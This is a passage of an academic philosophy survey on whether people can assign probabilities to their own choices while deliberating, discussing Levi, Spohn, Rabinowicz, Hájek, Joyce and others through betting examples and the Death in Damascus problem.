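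Marušić also argues that relying on such forecasts makes a reason seem weak merely because it is unlikely to move the person who has it. White replies with the case of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably walk out without confessing. If confessing is worth 100 to him, walking out is worth −1, and he has a 10 per cent chance of going through with it, then going in is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1, so he should go in. The forecast lowers the value of trying, but confessing is still counted at its full value of 100.

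### When a sound forecast is a bad excuse

White does not approve of every choice that comes out best in such sums. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and has just learned a friend's. He is almost certain to tell it eventually, so he thinks he may as well tell it now, when it will impress the popular crowd. Suppose that betraying his friend is worth −20 and impressing the crowd is worth 2. If he is sure to tell the secret anyway, telling it now is worth −18 and waiting is worth −20. Pierre should therefore tell it now, according to the same method that kept Clara off the phone.

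White rules this out with what he calls an anti-opportunism constraint. A person who expects to fall short may settle for second best, but the reasons that justify this must not also be reasons for preferring second best to the ideal course. Clara wants to spare her mother's feelings, and a kind call would do that too, so her reason counts. Pierre's wish to impress people is a reason to tell the secret rather than keep it for good, but loyalty outweighs it. He can't count that wish again on the grounds that he will be disloyal later. If the 2 doesn't count, he has no reason to tell the secret now. White would let him tell it now if he were otherwise likely to tell it when it would do his friend much more harm.

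Schwenkler and Bierson agree about Pierre but think White's rule is too strict. In their counterexample, a billionaire will give a huge sum to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it. To register, you would have to miss your child's piano recital, and you will probably not keep up the training. Suppose accepting the offer and finishing the race would be best. The recital is a reason to prefer declining even to accepting and finishing, so under White's rule it cannot count in favour of declining at all, which Schwenkler and Bierson find incredible.

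Schwenkler and Bierson's own explanation of Pierre's mistake draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. On this account, promises, rules and duties of trust exclude certain reasons from consideration, as well as adding weight to one side of a decision. Pierre's duty to his friend excludes telling the secret to impress people, whatever he expects to do later. The account doesn't treat a person's own failings as a special kind of evidence. If you were advising a fire service, you would count a candidate's cowardice against hiring him, and Schwenkler and Bierson think you should also count your own cowardice against accepting the job if the service offers it to you.

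In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi (2026) approaches the objection through cases where nothing goes wrong. Someone may decide to become a whistle-blower partly because she is sure that her resolve will hold. She is using a forecast of her own free conduct as a reason, and this seems perfectly responsible. So if something is wrong with Clara's forecast, the problem can't just be that she is predicting her own free conduct.

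Hieronymi thinks Clara's problem is that she expects to act differently from how she wants herself to act. Usually, a person who thinks it best to be kind can count on being kind, but Clara has to plan around her later decision as though someone else will make it. Hieronymi calls this a defect of agency and an ordinary kind of weakness of will, but thinks people who plan around such a defect can be taking responsibility for it.

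### Responsibility and coherence

Marušić's objection applies to later choices, which the crowding-out thesis allows people to forecast. Even if he is right that Clara shouldn't rely on her forecast, her probabilities are coherent and break no rule of Levi's or Spohn's. Pierre's reasoning is coherent too, and a more accurate forecast would not improve it. The thesis applies even to choices with no moral side, such as which trousers to put on.

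Some of Hieronymi's examples do bear on coherence, because they concern a present choice. She imagines that she is still deliberating about whether to adopt a child, but trusts a friend who is sure that she will. She is then certain of what she will choose while she is still choosing, which the weak thesis forbids. On Levi's view, her certainty means that not adopting is no longer an option for her. Hieronymi requires only that the outcome depend on her decision, which it still does, however sure she is of what she will decide. Levi and Hieronymi disagree about what makes something an option, but that question doesn't arise for Clara's forecast at noon.

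That changes if she calls after all and her mother asks about her love life. Clara must now choose whether to answer kindly, which is worth 10, or cruelly, which is worth −20, and her forecast of 0.3 can't help her choose. If she tells herself that she was always going to be cruel, and pretends that she therefore has nothing to decide, she is in what Hieronymi, following Sartre, calls bad faith. In White's example, a friend comes into a large sum of money and is asked what he will do with it. He says that he will probably gamble it away, and that anyone who knows him would say the same.

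## Betting on your own act, now or in advance

Someone could offer White's friend a bet on his own forecast that he will gamble his fortune away. Taking the bet would give him one more reason to gamble. A bet on next week's rain has no such effect, because the buyer can't make it rain. Spohn and Levi both used this difference to argue for the strong thesis. They started from the link between credences and betting rates, and tried to show that nobody can have an ordinary betting rate for an act she is choosing.

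### Spohn's argument from the net gain

On Saturday morning Nora is deciding whether to swim at the pool or stay at home with a book. She prefers the book, and the difference is worth 4 euros to her. A neighbour offers her a bet that she will swim. It costs 10 euros and pays 15 if she does. If she buys it and swims, she makes 5 euros, which more than makes up for missing her book. Suppose he instead offers a bet that costs 4 euros and pays 6. Swimming would then make her only 2 euros, so she does better to refuse the bet and read.

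The figures are from Rabinowicz, who uses them to explain the betting argument in Spohn's 1977 paper. In both bets the price is two thirds of the prize, but Nora buys the first and refuses the second, because the net gain (the prize minus the price) is 5 euros in the first and 2 in the second. If her bets showed her credence in swimming, she would buy both if it was above two thirds and neither if it was below. Spohn says a person accepts a bet on her own act if the gain is high enough to put that act at the top of her ranking, regardless of the odds.

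By the same reasoning, Nora would pay 90 euros for a bet that pays 100 if she swims, since a gain of 10 makes swimming the better option. But she would not pay 1 euro for a bet that pays 4, since a gain of 3 is too small to make her swim. This is strange because anyone willing to pay 90 per cent of the prize for a bet on rain would gladly pay 25 per cent.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, describe the problem as one of too many fair bets. If Nora buys the first bet, she can swim and be 1 euro better off than if she stayed at home without betting. If she sells it to the neighbour, she can stay at home and keep his 10 euros. She would therefore take either side of the bet, which makes it fair. The bet that costs 90 euros and pays 100 is fair for the same reason. The first bet would give her a credence of 0.67 in swimming, and the second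 a credence of 0.9.

Rabinowicz objects that Nora has to be sure of swimming once she has bought the bet. She loses the 10 euros she paid if she reads her book instead, and gains only 1 euro if she swims, so the bet is worth buying only if her chance of swimming afterwards is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Her control over the act isn't enough to make her that confident, because she can be certain that she will swim if she decides to and still doubt that she will decide to.

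She would have no such doubt if she were certain that she would always do what is best. But then, once she had worked out what was best, she would be certain, while still choosing, which option she would take. The weak thesis rules that out, and Spohn surely doesn't want to defend the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

A bigger prize weakens the objection. If the bet costs 10 euros and pays 110, Nora ends up 96 euros ahead if she swims and still only 10 behind if she reads, so the bet is worth taking if her chance of swimming is above 10/106, or about 9 per cent. Rabinowicz uses this to rebuild the argument without assuming certainty. Levi instead removes the doubt by treating the bet and the act as a single choice.

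### Levi's four options

Let the neighbour now offer a bet that Nora will stay at home and read, which is what she prefers anyway. It costs 10 euros and pays 15. She had two options before the offer and has four after it. Their values, compared with reading and not betting, are:

| | Buys the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | +5 | 0 |
| Swims | −14 | −4 |

The best of the four options is to buy the bet and read. This is still true at a price of 14 euros, when she makes 1 euro. At 15 she breaks even. So she would pay up to the whole prize, and her betting rate for reading is 15/15, or one.

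Levi then supposes that this rate is also Nora's credence. In that case she is certain that she will read, so swimming is no longer a serious possibility and, under his weak thesis, no longer an option. Her only remaining option is reading, which she prefers.

In general, if an agent had credences for her options, the principles of rational choice would permit every option still open to her and rule out none. Levi doesn't call this a contradiction, but he thinks a theory of rational choice must at least sometimes rule out things people could do, so he gives up the credences.

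Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't show that one is willing to do either alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to pull out and accelerate, but if he isn't sure he will pull out, he had better not accelerate. Similarly, if Nora pays 15 euros for a prize of 15, she can't gain anything, and she loses her 15 euros if she goes swimming instead of reading. If she is 98 per cent confident that she will read, the bet by itself is worth 0.98 × 15 = 14.70 euros to her. On Rabinowicz's view, this is the price that would show her credence, because it concerns the bet alone.

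Levi answered in 2007 that this doubt cannot arise in his example. "Buy the bet and read" is one of Nora's four options, and having an option means being sure that one will carry it out if one chooses it. He also asks what it could mean to consider the bet by itself. If Nora is choosing between reading and swimming, she can only consider the bet in combination with one or the other. If she is not choosing between them, she can only accept or refuse the bet. Her credence that she will read then sets the price, as it would for a bet on rain, but the prediction cannot interfere with her deliberation about reading because she isn't deliberating about it.

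This is a good answer to the worry about whether Nora would follow through. But if she decides on the bet and the act together, she pays 15 euros because she has decided to read, and we can't tell from the price how likely she thought it was that she would. Levi accepts this. He says that the betting rate of someone who is still choosing, if she has one at all, does not reveal her degree of belief. He also says he always meant his argument to be conditional on credences and betting rates being the same, but had failed to say so in print.

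At this point the betting argument depends on his remaining claim, that credences for one's options have no useful role in deliberation.

Rabinowicz also considers ties. Suppose Nora likes the book and the pool equally, and the neighbour lets her buy a bet on either one, but not both. She could pay 15 euros for a bet that returns 15 if she reads, and then read, at no loss. The same is true of swimming. Levi's way of finding the fair price would therefore give her a credence of one in each, which is impossible.

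Levi replies that no rational agent would pay the full prize for both bets. This is true, but Rabinowicz had ruled out buying both. Rabinowicz remarks that the tie would give Levi a shorter proof of the strong thesis, one that doesn't need the weak thesis. The tie could equally show that prices of this kind don't measure belief.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek questions the steps from credence to empty principles. He sees no reason why a rational person must be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about herself rarely supports that much confidence. Even if she is certain, she may need time to work out which option is best, and until then the worse options are still possible for all she knows. Levi's example avoids this because his agent already prefers one option to the other when the bet arrives. Nora knows that the book is worth 4 euros more to her than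 the pool, so she has almost finished deliberating. A person at that stage may well be close to certain of what she will do, but it doesn't follow that she was certain an hour earlier, before she had compared the two.

### When the offer changes the forecast

Rabinowicz's rebuilt version of Spohn's argument requires only that Nora think she would be likely to swim if she bet on it. Suppose that with no bet on offer, she thinks it 10 per cent likely that she will swim today. To measure that credence by betting, the neighbour would have to see whether she treats 1.50 euros as the fair price for a bet that pays 15 if she swims. But at that price, swimming would make her 13.50 euros, far more than the 4 she would lose by missing her book, so she would probably buy the bet and swim. She can see this as soon as she hears the offer, so her credence in swimming is no longer 10 per cent.

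A betting rate is a disposition to take certain bets if someone offers them, so it shouldn't depend on whether anyone does. But Nora's credence in swimming depends on whether someone offers her a bet, so if credences have to be betting rates, she has no credence in swimming.

The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring belief by bets in 1926, had already noticed that offering a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure. In a passage that Rabinowicz and Eriksson quote, he compares this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge in it, which changes the distribution one wanted to measure.

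This version of the argument applies even if Nora is not choosing now. If the neighbour offers her a bet today that she will swim next Saturday, she will still have the bet next Saturday, which gives her an extra reason to swim. So the offer raises her forecast for next week just as it raised her forecast for this morning. By the same reasoning, she would have no credence about swimming next Saturday either, or about anything else she might be paid to do later. Hájek makes a similar complaint about Spohn's original argument, which does not have deliberation as a premise.

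Levi and Spohn both allow forecasts of later choices, so supporters of the argument have to find some difference between betting on a present choice and betting on a later one.

### A bet that one forgets

Rabinowicz considers a possible repair, in which the neighbour offers Nora the bet on next Saturday and tells her that she will forget it as soon as she buys it. The bet stays in force, and he will remind her of it only when the day is over. Next Saturday she will choose between the pool and her book as if she had never bet. Knowing this, she has no reason to change her forecast when she hears the offer, so she has an ordinary betting rate. If she thinks it 55 per cent likely that she will swim and the prize is 20 euros, she should buy the bet at any price below 11 euros and sell it at any price above.

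Forgetting the bet seems to work for this morning's choice as well. If Nora could buy a bet on swimming today and forget it before she chose, the bet would not affect her choice, and she would have a betting rate for a present option. The repair would then defend forecasts of later acts only by defeating the argument against credences for present ones.

The defender answers that Nora has no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now. If she is choosing between the pool and the book, she has to decide about the bet at the same moment, so it will be among her reasons. With a later choice, she can forget the bet before she starts to choose. The time that matters is between the bet and the choice, not between the bet and the act. If Nora decides this morning, once and for all, to swim next Saturday, and considers the bet while she is deciding, forgetting it by Sunday won't help, because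 it has already influenced her decision.

Bets of this kind are fictional, but Rabinowicz lets the defender reply that betting tests always are, somewhat. When a stranger offers a bet on a horse, a sensible person wonders what the stranger knows, and the offer alone may change her opinion of the horse. People who measure credences by bets assume that no such suspicions arise, for instance by imagining that a random device makes the offers. A forgotten bet requires more imagination, but it is at least logically possible when the bet is on a later choice.

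By 2014 Rabinowicz and Eriksson were less sympathetic to this defence. They call the forgotten bet a heavy idealisation, and argue that the more outlandish the test, the less plausible it is that credences just are the bets people would make in it. They think people who design such tests rely on a prior understanding of what the credences are. For example, the neighbour makes Nora forget the bet because he already knows that an ordinary bet would mismeasure her forecast.

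The repair also treats two very similar states of mind differently. On Friday evening, before Nora has begun to choose, a forgotten bet could show that she thinks she is 10 per cent likely to swim in the morning. On Saturday morning no such bet is possible. But her evidence about herself hasn't changed, just as Karl's hadn't when he opened the wardrobe, so the test's failure is a poor reason to think that she no longer has that credence.

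### What the bets measure

Rabinowicz concedes to defenders of the strong thesis that someone who has to decide about a bet and an act at the same moment has no betting rate for the act, because either she can't consider the bet separately or the offer changes how likely she is to act. The strong thesis would follow if all credences were betting rates, but Rabinowicz denies that they are. The philosopher James Joyce similarly argues in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

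Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve a choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can imagine lying awake in a panic at five in the morning. The bet interferes with measuring his credence that he will sleep tonight, but nobody would infer from this that he has no such credence.

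He adds that Levi himself gives up the identification elsewhere. According to a well-known argument, someone who doesn't update her credences in the standard way will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Levi replied that she would see the loss coming and turn down some of them. But then she refuses bets that are fair by her credences.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson explain more exactly what goes wrong. Whether a person will bet on something depends on how likely she thinks it would be if she were offered the bet and took it. This is often the same as how likely she thinks it is, but for her own acts it usually isn't. Nora's eagerness to pay 1.50 euros for a prize of 15 shows that she would probably swim if she had made the bet. She can still think it 10 per cent likely that she will swim if nobody offers her a bet.

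A defender could still say that Nora is disposed to bet at 10 per cent but loses that disposition whenever someone makes an offer. Philosophers have described a similar case, in which a wire would conduct electricity when touched if a circuit breaker didn't cut it off at the first touch. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find the comparison attractive, but they doubt that anyone should believe in dispositions that disappear so regularly when tested.

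Rabinowicz thinks that credences for present options can keep some connection to betting. He imagines Nora committing herself to buy or sell a bet on swimming, whichever the neighbour later requires, with no idea which it will be. He argues that the commitment gives her no new reason to swim or to stay at home, because she can't tell whether swimming would win or lose her money.

Under a cautious rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value, she should accept only if neither side of the bet has a negative expected value. If the prize is 15 euros and her credence that she will swim is 0.1, only a price of 1.50 euros meets this condition. At 3 euros, buying would have an expected value of 1.50 − 3 = −1.50 euros, so she should refuse. The one price she accepts, divided by the prize, therefore gives her credence.

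Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, and that Nora would have a motive again if she had any hint of which side she would have to take. He also notes that Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty would require her to refuse even at 1.50, because she might lose money.

A further difficulty seems to arise if Nora has to choose before she learns which side of the bet she is on. Once committed, she could lose up to 13.50 euros by swimming, if she turns out to have sold the bet, but at most 1.50 by reading. The cautious rule that led her to accept would then count against swimming. The two risks are equal only when the price is half the prize, so the commitment is harmless only if her credence is one half.

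The betting arguments show that people lack ordinary betting rates for acts they are choosing. This would mean that they also lack credences for those acts only if credences and betting rates were the same thing, and Hájek's sleepless night is a good reason to think that they are not.

### How the ban spreads to later acts

Someone who accepts the strong thesis for other reasons must still give up some forecasts of later acts, as Ines did while she was deciding about her lease. The formula used in her case follows from the probability calculus alone.

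Let X be Nora's buying a season ticket for the pool, which she is deciding about this morning, and let L be her swimming next Saturday, which she will decide about then. She thinks she will swim with probability 0.9 if she buys the ticket and 0.2 if she doesn't. An overall probability for L has to be an average of these two numbers, weighted by how likely she is to buy the ticket:

P(L) = P(X) × P(L given X) + [1 − P(X)] × P(L given not X).

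Subtracting P(L given not X) from both sides leaves

P(L) − P(L given not X) = P(X) × [P(L given X) − P(L given not X)],

and dividing by the square bracket gives

P(X) = [P(L) − P(L given not X)] / [P(L given X) − P(L given not X)].

If Nora keeps her earlier forecast of 0.55 for next Saturday, then P(X) = (0.55 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. That is a probability for a present option, so under the strong thesis she has to drop the 0.55.

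A bet on a later act can also prevent Nora from having a probability for that act. If the neighbour actually offers her an ordinary bet that she will swim next Saturday, buying it is one of her present options, and she is more likely to swim if she buys it. She therefore can't have an overall probability for swimming while she considers the offer. But as Rabinowicz points out, there may be no offer. The formula affects only later acts that depend on options she has now, whereas the rebuilt betting argument would have ruled out a forecast of any later act that someone might pay her to do.

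If the ticket made no difference to whether she swam, the two conditional probabilities would be equal and the bracket would be zero. She could then keep her forecast for next Saturday, because it would imply nothing about the ticket.

Even a very small difference between the conditional probabilities restores the strict ban. If they are 0.56 and 0.54, an overall forecast of exactly 0.55 again gives P(X) = 0.5. In practice Nora would lose little, because she could still say that her chance of swimming is between 54 and 56 per cent. That range follows from the two conditional forecasts whether or not she buys the ticket, so it implies nothing about whether she will. When the conditional probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the range is too wide to be of much use.

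Hájek describes the opposite extreme. He is choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday and believes he will choose the same way next Tuesday, for the same reasons. His probability of pizza next Tuesday is then one given pizza tonight and zero given Chinese food tonight, so his forecast for next Tuesday has to equal his probability of pizza tonight. If the thesis is right that he can't have a probability for tonight's choice, he can't forecast next Tuesday's either, or the dinner of a twin who always chooses as he does. Hájek counts these results against the thesis, though he admits that its defenders can accept them.

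They can do so without making decisions harder, because Nora needs only the two conditional forecasts to work out whether the ticket is worth its price. But without the 0.55, if a friend asked whether to expect her at the pool next Saturday, she could say only that it depended on the ticket.

The two conditional forecasts remain because they are compatible with every probability for buying the ticket. If P(X) were 0.1, P(L) would be 0.27, and if P(X) were 0.9, P(L) would be 0.83, but the conditional forecasts would still be 0.9 and 0.2. This is harder to see from the textbook definition of P(L given X), which is the probability of L and X together divided by the probability of X, because that fraction has no value if X has no probability.

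Hájek rejects the strong thesis, and thinks the definition is wrong in any case. He argues that the probability of a thing given itself should be one, even if the thing has no probability of its own. Rabinowicz lets an agent have gaps in her probabilities, provided that some consistent set of numbers could fill them. Spohn prefers a decision model by the American theorist Peter Fishburn, which has a separate set of probabilities for each act and none for the acts themselves. In such a model, Nora has one forecast of next Saturday for buying the ticket and another for not buying it.

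Not every conditional probability is safe, however. Suppose Nora also thinks that if she swims next Saturday, the chance that she will have bought the ticket is 9/11, or about 82 per cent. On its own this number would not give her a probability for buying the ticket. Together with the 0.9 and the 0.2, it does. The calculus requires that

9/11 = 0.9 × P(X) / [0.9 × P(X) + 0.2 × (1 − P(X))],

and the only solution is P(X) = 0.5. Rabinowicz makes the same point with four conditional probabilities, two in each direction, but here three are enough. While she is deciding about the ticket, Nora can keep her forecasts of swimming given each of her options, but she has to give up the 82 per cent.

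## Giving yourself a 70 per cent chance while you choose

Nora had to give up her forecast for next Saturday only because it implied a probability that she would buy the ticket, and she was still deciding whether to buy it. Critics of the strong thesis see nothing wrong with assigning that probability. If they are right, she can keep all her forecasts, and later choices need no exemption.

Lena has job offers from universities in Leeds and Cork and has been weighing them for a week. She puts the chance that she will go to Leeds at 70 per cent. While she is still deliberating, the dean in Leeds adds 10,000 dollars to the salary, and she raises the chance to 80 per cent. Hájek, who describes a case like this, finds the change natural and thinks it is inconsistent with the thesis. Lena is uncertain about what she will do, and he regards probability as our best theory of uncertainty, so he thinks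 anyone who says she may not assign a probability to her choice needs a good argument.

### Hájek's replies

Hájek sorts the arguments for the thesis under four headings: agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory.

On agency, he first replies to the philosopher Huw Price, who has argued that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about what she will choose. Hájek answers that Lena knows how she has chosen in the past, as her friends do, and may also feel a slight inclination towards Leeds that nobody else can detect. Price has also argued that a deliberating agent has a special authority about her own acts that overrides any prediction. Hájek thinks this would be a reason for Lena's friends, who lack that authority, to have no probability for Leeds, but not a reason for Lena to have none.

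The philosopher Jennie Louise describes another argument from agency. When Lena deliberates, she assumes that she can act on her reasons, but when she predicts her choice, she seems to treat herself as an object moved by causes outside her control. Hájek objects that Lena's friends can forecast her choice while regarding her as perfectly free, and that Lena can do the same for a choice she will face next year. This is a problem for any argument from agency, because defenders of the thesis allow people to forecast their later choices, which will also be free.

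Levi's vacuity worry is that if agents had credences for their options, the principles of choice would never rule anything out. Hájek thinks the argument depends on an odd sense of "available". Once Lena has decided against Cork, she no longer believes she might go there, but she is still able to go, and she can still use the principles of choice to check that Leeds is better.

He also considers ties. Someone who likes red and white wine equally might toss a fair coin to choose between them, and she should then give each wine a probability of one half. A defender can reply that she made her choice when she decided to toss the coin, and that the wine now depends on how it lands.

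Hájek thinks the betting arguments fail because credences are not betting rates. The remaining argument is Spohn's claim that, in decision theory, probabilities for acts play no part in choices. Hájek borrows a reply from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In orthodox decision theory, how much a person wants something outside her control, such as a sunny weekend, plays no part in her choices either, yet she plainly has the wish.

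Hájek also points to uses of these credences in game theory. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, players allow for a tiny chance that anyone, including themselves, will make a move by mistake. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on a signal they have all observed, and each player's probabilities for her own acts are common knowledge.

A defender of the strong thesis can explain both examples. A slip is a failure to do what one chose, and the thesis covers only the choice. Before the signal arrives, a player's response to it is a later choice, so she can forecast it.

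### Setting aside the evidence about oneself

James Joyce rejects the strong thesis but agrees with its supporters that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to take the job in Leeds, so I should". He thinks you can give yourself a 70 per cent chance of taking the job without committing this fallacy, because the probability of an act plays no part in calculating what the act is worth.

Joyce uses these probabilities to explain how decisions lead to acts. Following the philosopher David Velleman, he holds that Lena's decision to go to Leeds involves a belief that she will go. Under the right conditions, having this belief makes it true. As Leeds starts to look better to her, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and she has decided when she becomes certain.

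Joyce (2007) concluded that an agent who is deliberating and regards herself as free may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do. He called this the evidential autonomy thesis, and Liu and Price (2019) quote it in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Suppose Lena has turned down every job abroad she has been offered. She can still become certain that she will go to Leeds, because her decision to go gives her new evidence that outweighs her record. In a footnote, Joyce limits this freedom to acts the agent is currently deliberating about, and excludes those that will result from future deliberations.

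Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs are enough to explain this freedom. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up makes itself true, but that doesn't entitle someone predicting the toss to ignore evidence that the coin is biased towards heads.

Joyce's claim about the fallacy may also be too strong. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes Bob, who does something if someone gives him less than a 50 per cent chance of doing it, and otherwise refuses. If he also enjoys defying his own predictions, it seems reasonable for him to take them into account, although none of them will come true. Liu and Price respond to a similar case, in which someone acts to prove her own prediction right. They say her reason is her memory of making the prediction, not the prediction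 itself.

### Toast today and toast tomorrow

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, propose a different explanation of why Lena can set her record aside. (The capitals stand for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", Hájek's name for the thesis.) They draw on the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than examine your own mind. Moran calls this feature of first-person thought transparency. It doesn't extend to your past beliefs, so if someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you have to search your memory. Similarly, Moran says, a person who asks herself what she is going to do now normally answers by working out what to do.

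Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the question about today by making a decision, and if he says yes and then leaves the toast, she can charge him for it. His answer about tomorrow is a forecast, and if it turns out wrong, she can complain but can't charge him.

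After a week of wrong forecasts, she asks him sarcastically whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. He is still deciding, so he can answer the second question only by answering the first, which leaves him nothing to estimate.

This explains the exemption for later choices better than the betting arguments did. The guest can't order tomorrow's toast this morning, so he can't answer the question about tomorrow by deciding. He has to consider his habits and how hungry he is likely to be. If the owner made guests order a day ahead, the guest could answer by deciding, even though he would still eat the toast at the same time.

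Liu and Price point out that Ramsey made a similar distinction in 1929. He wrote that an act a person is deliberating about is not "an intellectual problem", since she can make it true or false. But he allowed that she can treat her future act as such a problem by asking "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

It is less clear that transparency rules out a probability for today's toast. If the guest has ordered toast on six of the last seven mornings, he could remember this while he decides. Liu and Price accept that a phone in his pocket might calculate his chance of ordering toast, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it shares no responsibility for the decision. They also let him keep a record of the credence he had before he started to deliberate. They object only if he works out a credence from evidence about himself as part of deliberating. Their position is close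 to the milder reading Rabinowicz described, on which an agent has the number but doesn't use it.

Hájek objects that under the strong thesis, credences vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, although the usual rules let credences change only in response to evidence. Liu and Price reply with the example of Miss Marple, who is 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something important and spends the afternoon thinking about it. It would be misleading to say at three o'clock that her credence is still 75 per cent, but nobody can say yet what the new figure is. Gaps like this are normal for anyone who needs time to think. The comparison is imperfect because Marple has new evidence, while Lena may have none when she starts to choose. Liu and Price rely on transparency to explain that difference.

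Liu and Price also claim that Joyce agrees with the thesis but puts it in different terms. When Joyce says that Lena is becoming more confident that she will go to Leeds, Ramsey would say that she is forming an intention to go and will believe she is going once she has formed it. Liu and Price think this is mostly a disagreement about whether to call an intention a belief, and that both views let Lena set aside her past record while she chooses.

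They are right about the record. But in Joyce's example, Lena assigns a probability to choosing Leeds throughout her deliberation, and Joyce calls such probabilities "compulsory" for explaining how people act. Levi and Spohn say she has no such probability, so Joyce still rejects the strong thesis as they state it.

### A 30 per cent chance of running a marathon

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova takes a middle position. Her main example comes from Marušić's work on resolutions. A woman is thinking about running a marathon, which means months of training, and she has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. In a second version, she always keeps such resolutions, but the organisers choose runners by lottery and she has a 30 per cent chance of a place.

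A bookmaker should offer the same odds on the runner winning the lottery as on her keeping up her training. Vavova thinks the runner should not treat the two alike, because only the training is up to her. If she thinks of her training as a matter of luck, she is mistaken about what she controls and may bring about her own failure.

She should not ignore the 30 per cent either. A smoker who doesn't realise how hard it is to quit may try without support, at a stressful time, and fail for that reason. Vavova therefore says that deliberation "complicates" prediction without crowding it out.

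Vavova sketches two ways this might work. The runner could accept that her chance of success is 30 per cent and still be more confident than that, because success is up to her. This breaks the Principal Principle, a widely held rule that credences must match known chances. (Hájek uses the same rule against the strong thesis. If Lena learned that the chance of her choosing Leeds was 0.7, the rule would require her to have a credence of 0.7 that she will choose it, which the thesis forbids.) Or the runner could trust the 30 per cent less than she would trust a lottery's published odds. Vavova doesn't work out either idea in detail, so we don't know how confident the runner should be.

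Her view is mainly about acts that are hard to carry out, and she considers the choice of a wine too easy to be interesting. This focus makes her view less relevant to the strong thesis. Whether the runner trains on a wet morning in March is a later choice, like Clara's tone on the phone, so the strong thesis already allows the runner a probability for it. Vavova has found a problem with how to use such forecasts, but it leaves open whether Lena can have a 70 per cent probability for Leeds while she is choosing.

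### Death in Damascus

In some models of deliberation, an agent needs a probability for her present act to choose. A standard example is Death in Damascus, a problem the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) gives a version with numbers. Tereza is in Damascus when she meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death is very good at predicting where people will be, and he has already written in his appointment book which city he will visit. She dies if they are in the same city. Survival adds 10 units of utility for her, and fleeing subtracts 1.

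| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 10 |
| Flees | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, whichever city she chooses. If f is Tereza's credence that she will flee, and q is her credence that Death will be in Aleppo, then

q = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f.

Under causal decision theory, she should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best results. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the usual rule, which weights each outcome by how likely the agent thinks it is that the world is a certain way, whatever she does. Tereza can't change the appointment book, so she uses q for both acts:

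value of staying = 10q

value of fleeing = 9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q.

Suppose she starts 70 per cent confident that she will flee. Then q is 0.696, so staying is worth 6.96 and fleeing 2.04. This makes her lean towards staying. But if her confidence that she will flee falls to 20 per cent, q falls to 0.206, so staying is worth 2.06 and fleeing 6.94. The more she leans towards either city, the more likely Death is to be there, and the better the other city looks.

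The philosopher Brian Skyrms models deliberation as gradually adjusting credences like f. In his model, as Khan presents it, f changes at a rate proportional to the difference in value between the two acts. For example, if Tereza repeatedly changes f by one fiftieth of the difference, f goes from 0.70 to 0.60, then to 0.54 and 0.51.

It settles where the acts are equally good. This happens when 10q = 9 − 10q, so q is 0.45 and f is 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, but the payoffs and the 99 per cent reliability give 0.449.) Tereza is then still undecided, with no reason to lean further either way. On Joyce's version of the theory, she could let a random device send her to Aleppo with that probability. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius counts ending deliberation with such credences as a decision in itself, which he calls a mixed decision.

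Hájek considers this a powerful use for the credences that the thesis forbids. Skyrms used models of this kind to explain arms races and how conventions emerge, and to derive several equilibria of game theory from maximising expected utility.

Tereza's credence also passes Spohn's test, because it can show up in her choices. If she had to act at once, she would stay if f were 0.7 and flee if it were 0.2. The example is also awkward for Joyce, who says that an act's probability plays no part in working out what the act is worth. Neither of the two values contains f directly, but both contain q, which f determines.

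A defender of the strong thesis can answer that Tereza doesn't need f or q. She can keep the two conditional probabilities that Death will be in Aleppo, which are 0.01 if she stays and 0.99 if she flees. Staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9, so she should stay. Evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the world, would handle the case this way. The calculation needs no probability for the act if conditional probabilities can exist without one, as Hájek himself believes they can.

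Causal decision theorists will object that Tereza is choosing as if she could change the appointment book. According to Liu and Price, Levi accepted that the thesis conflicts with causal decision theory, and he counted the conflict against the theory.

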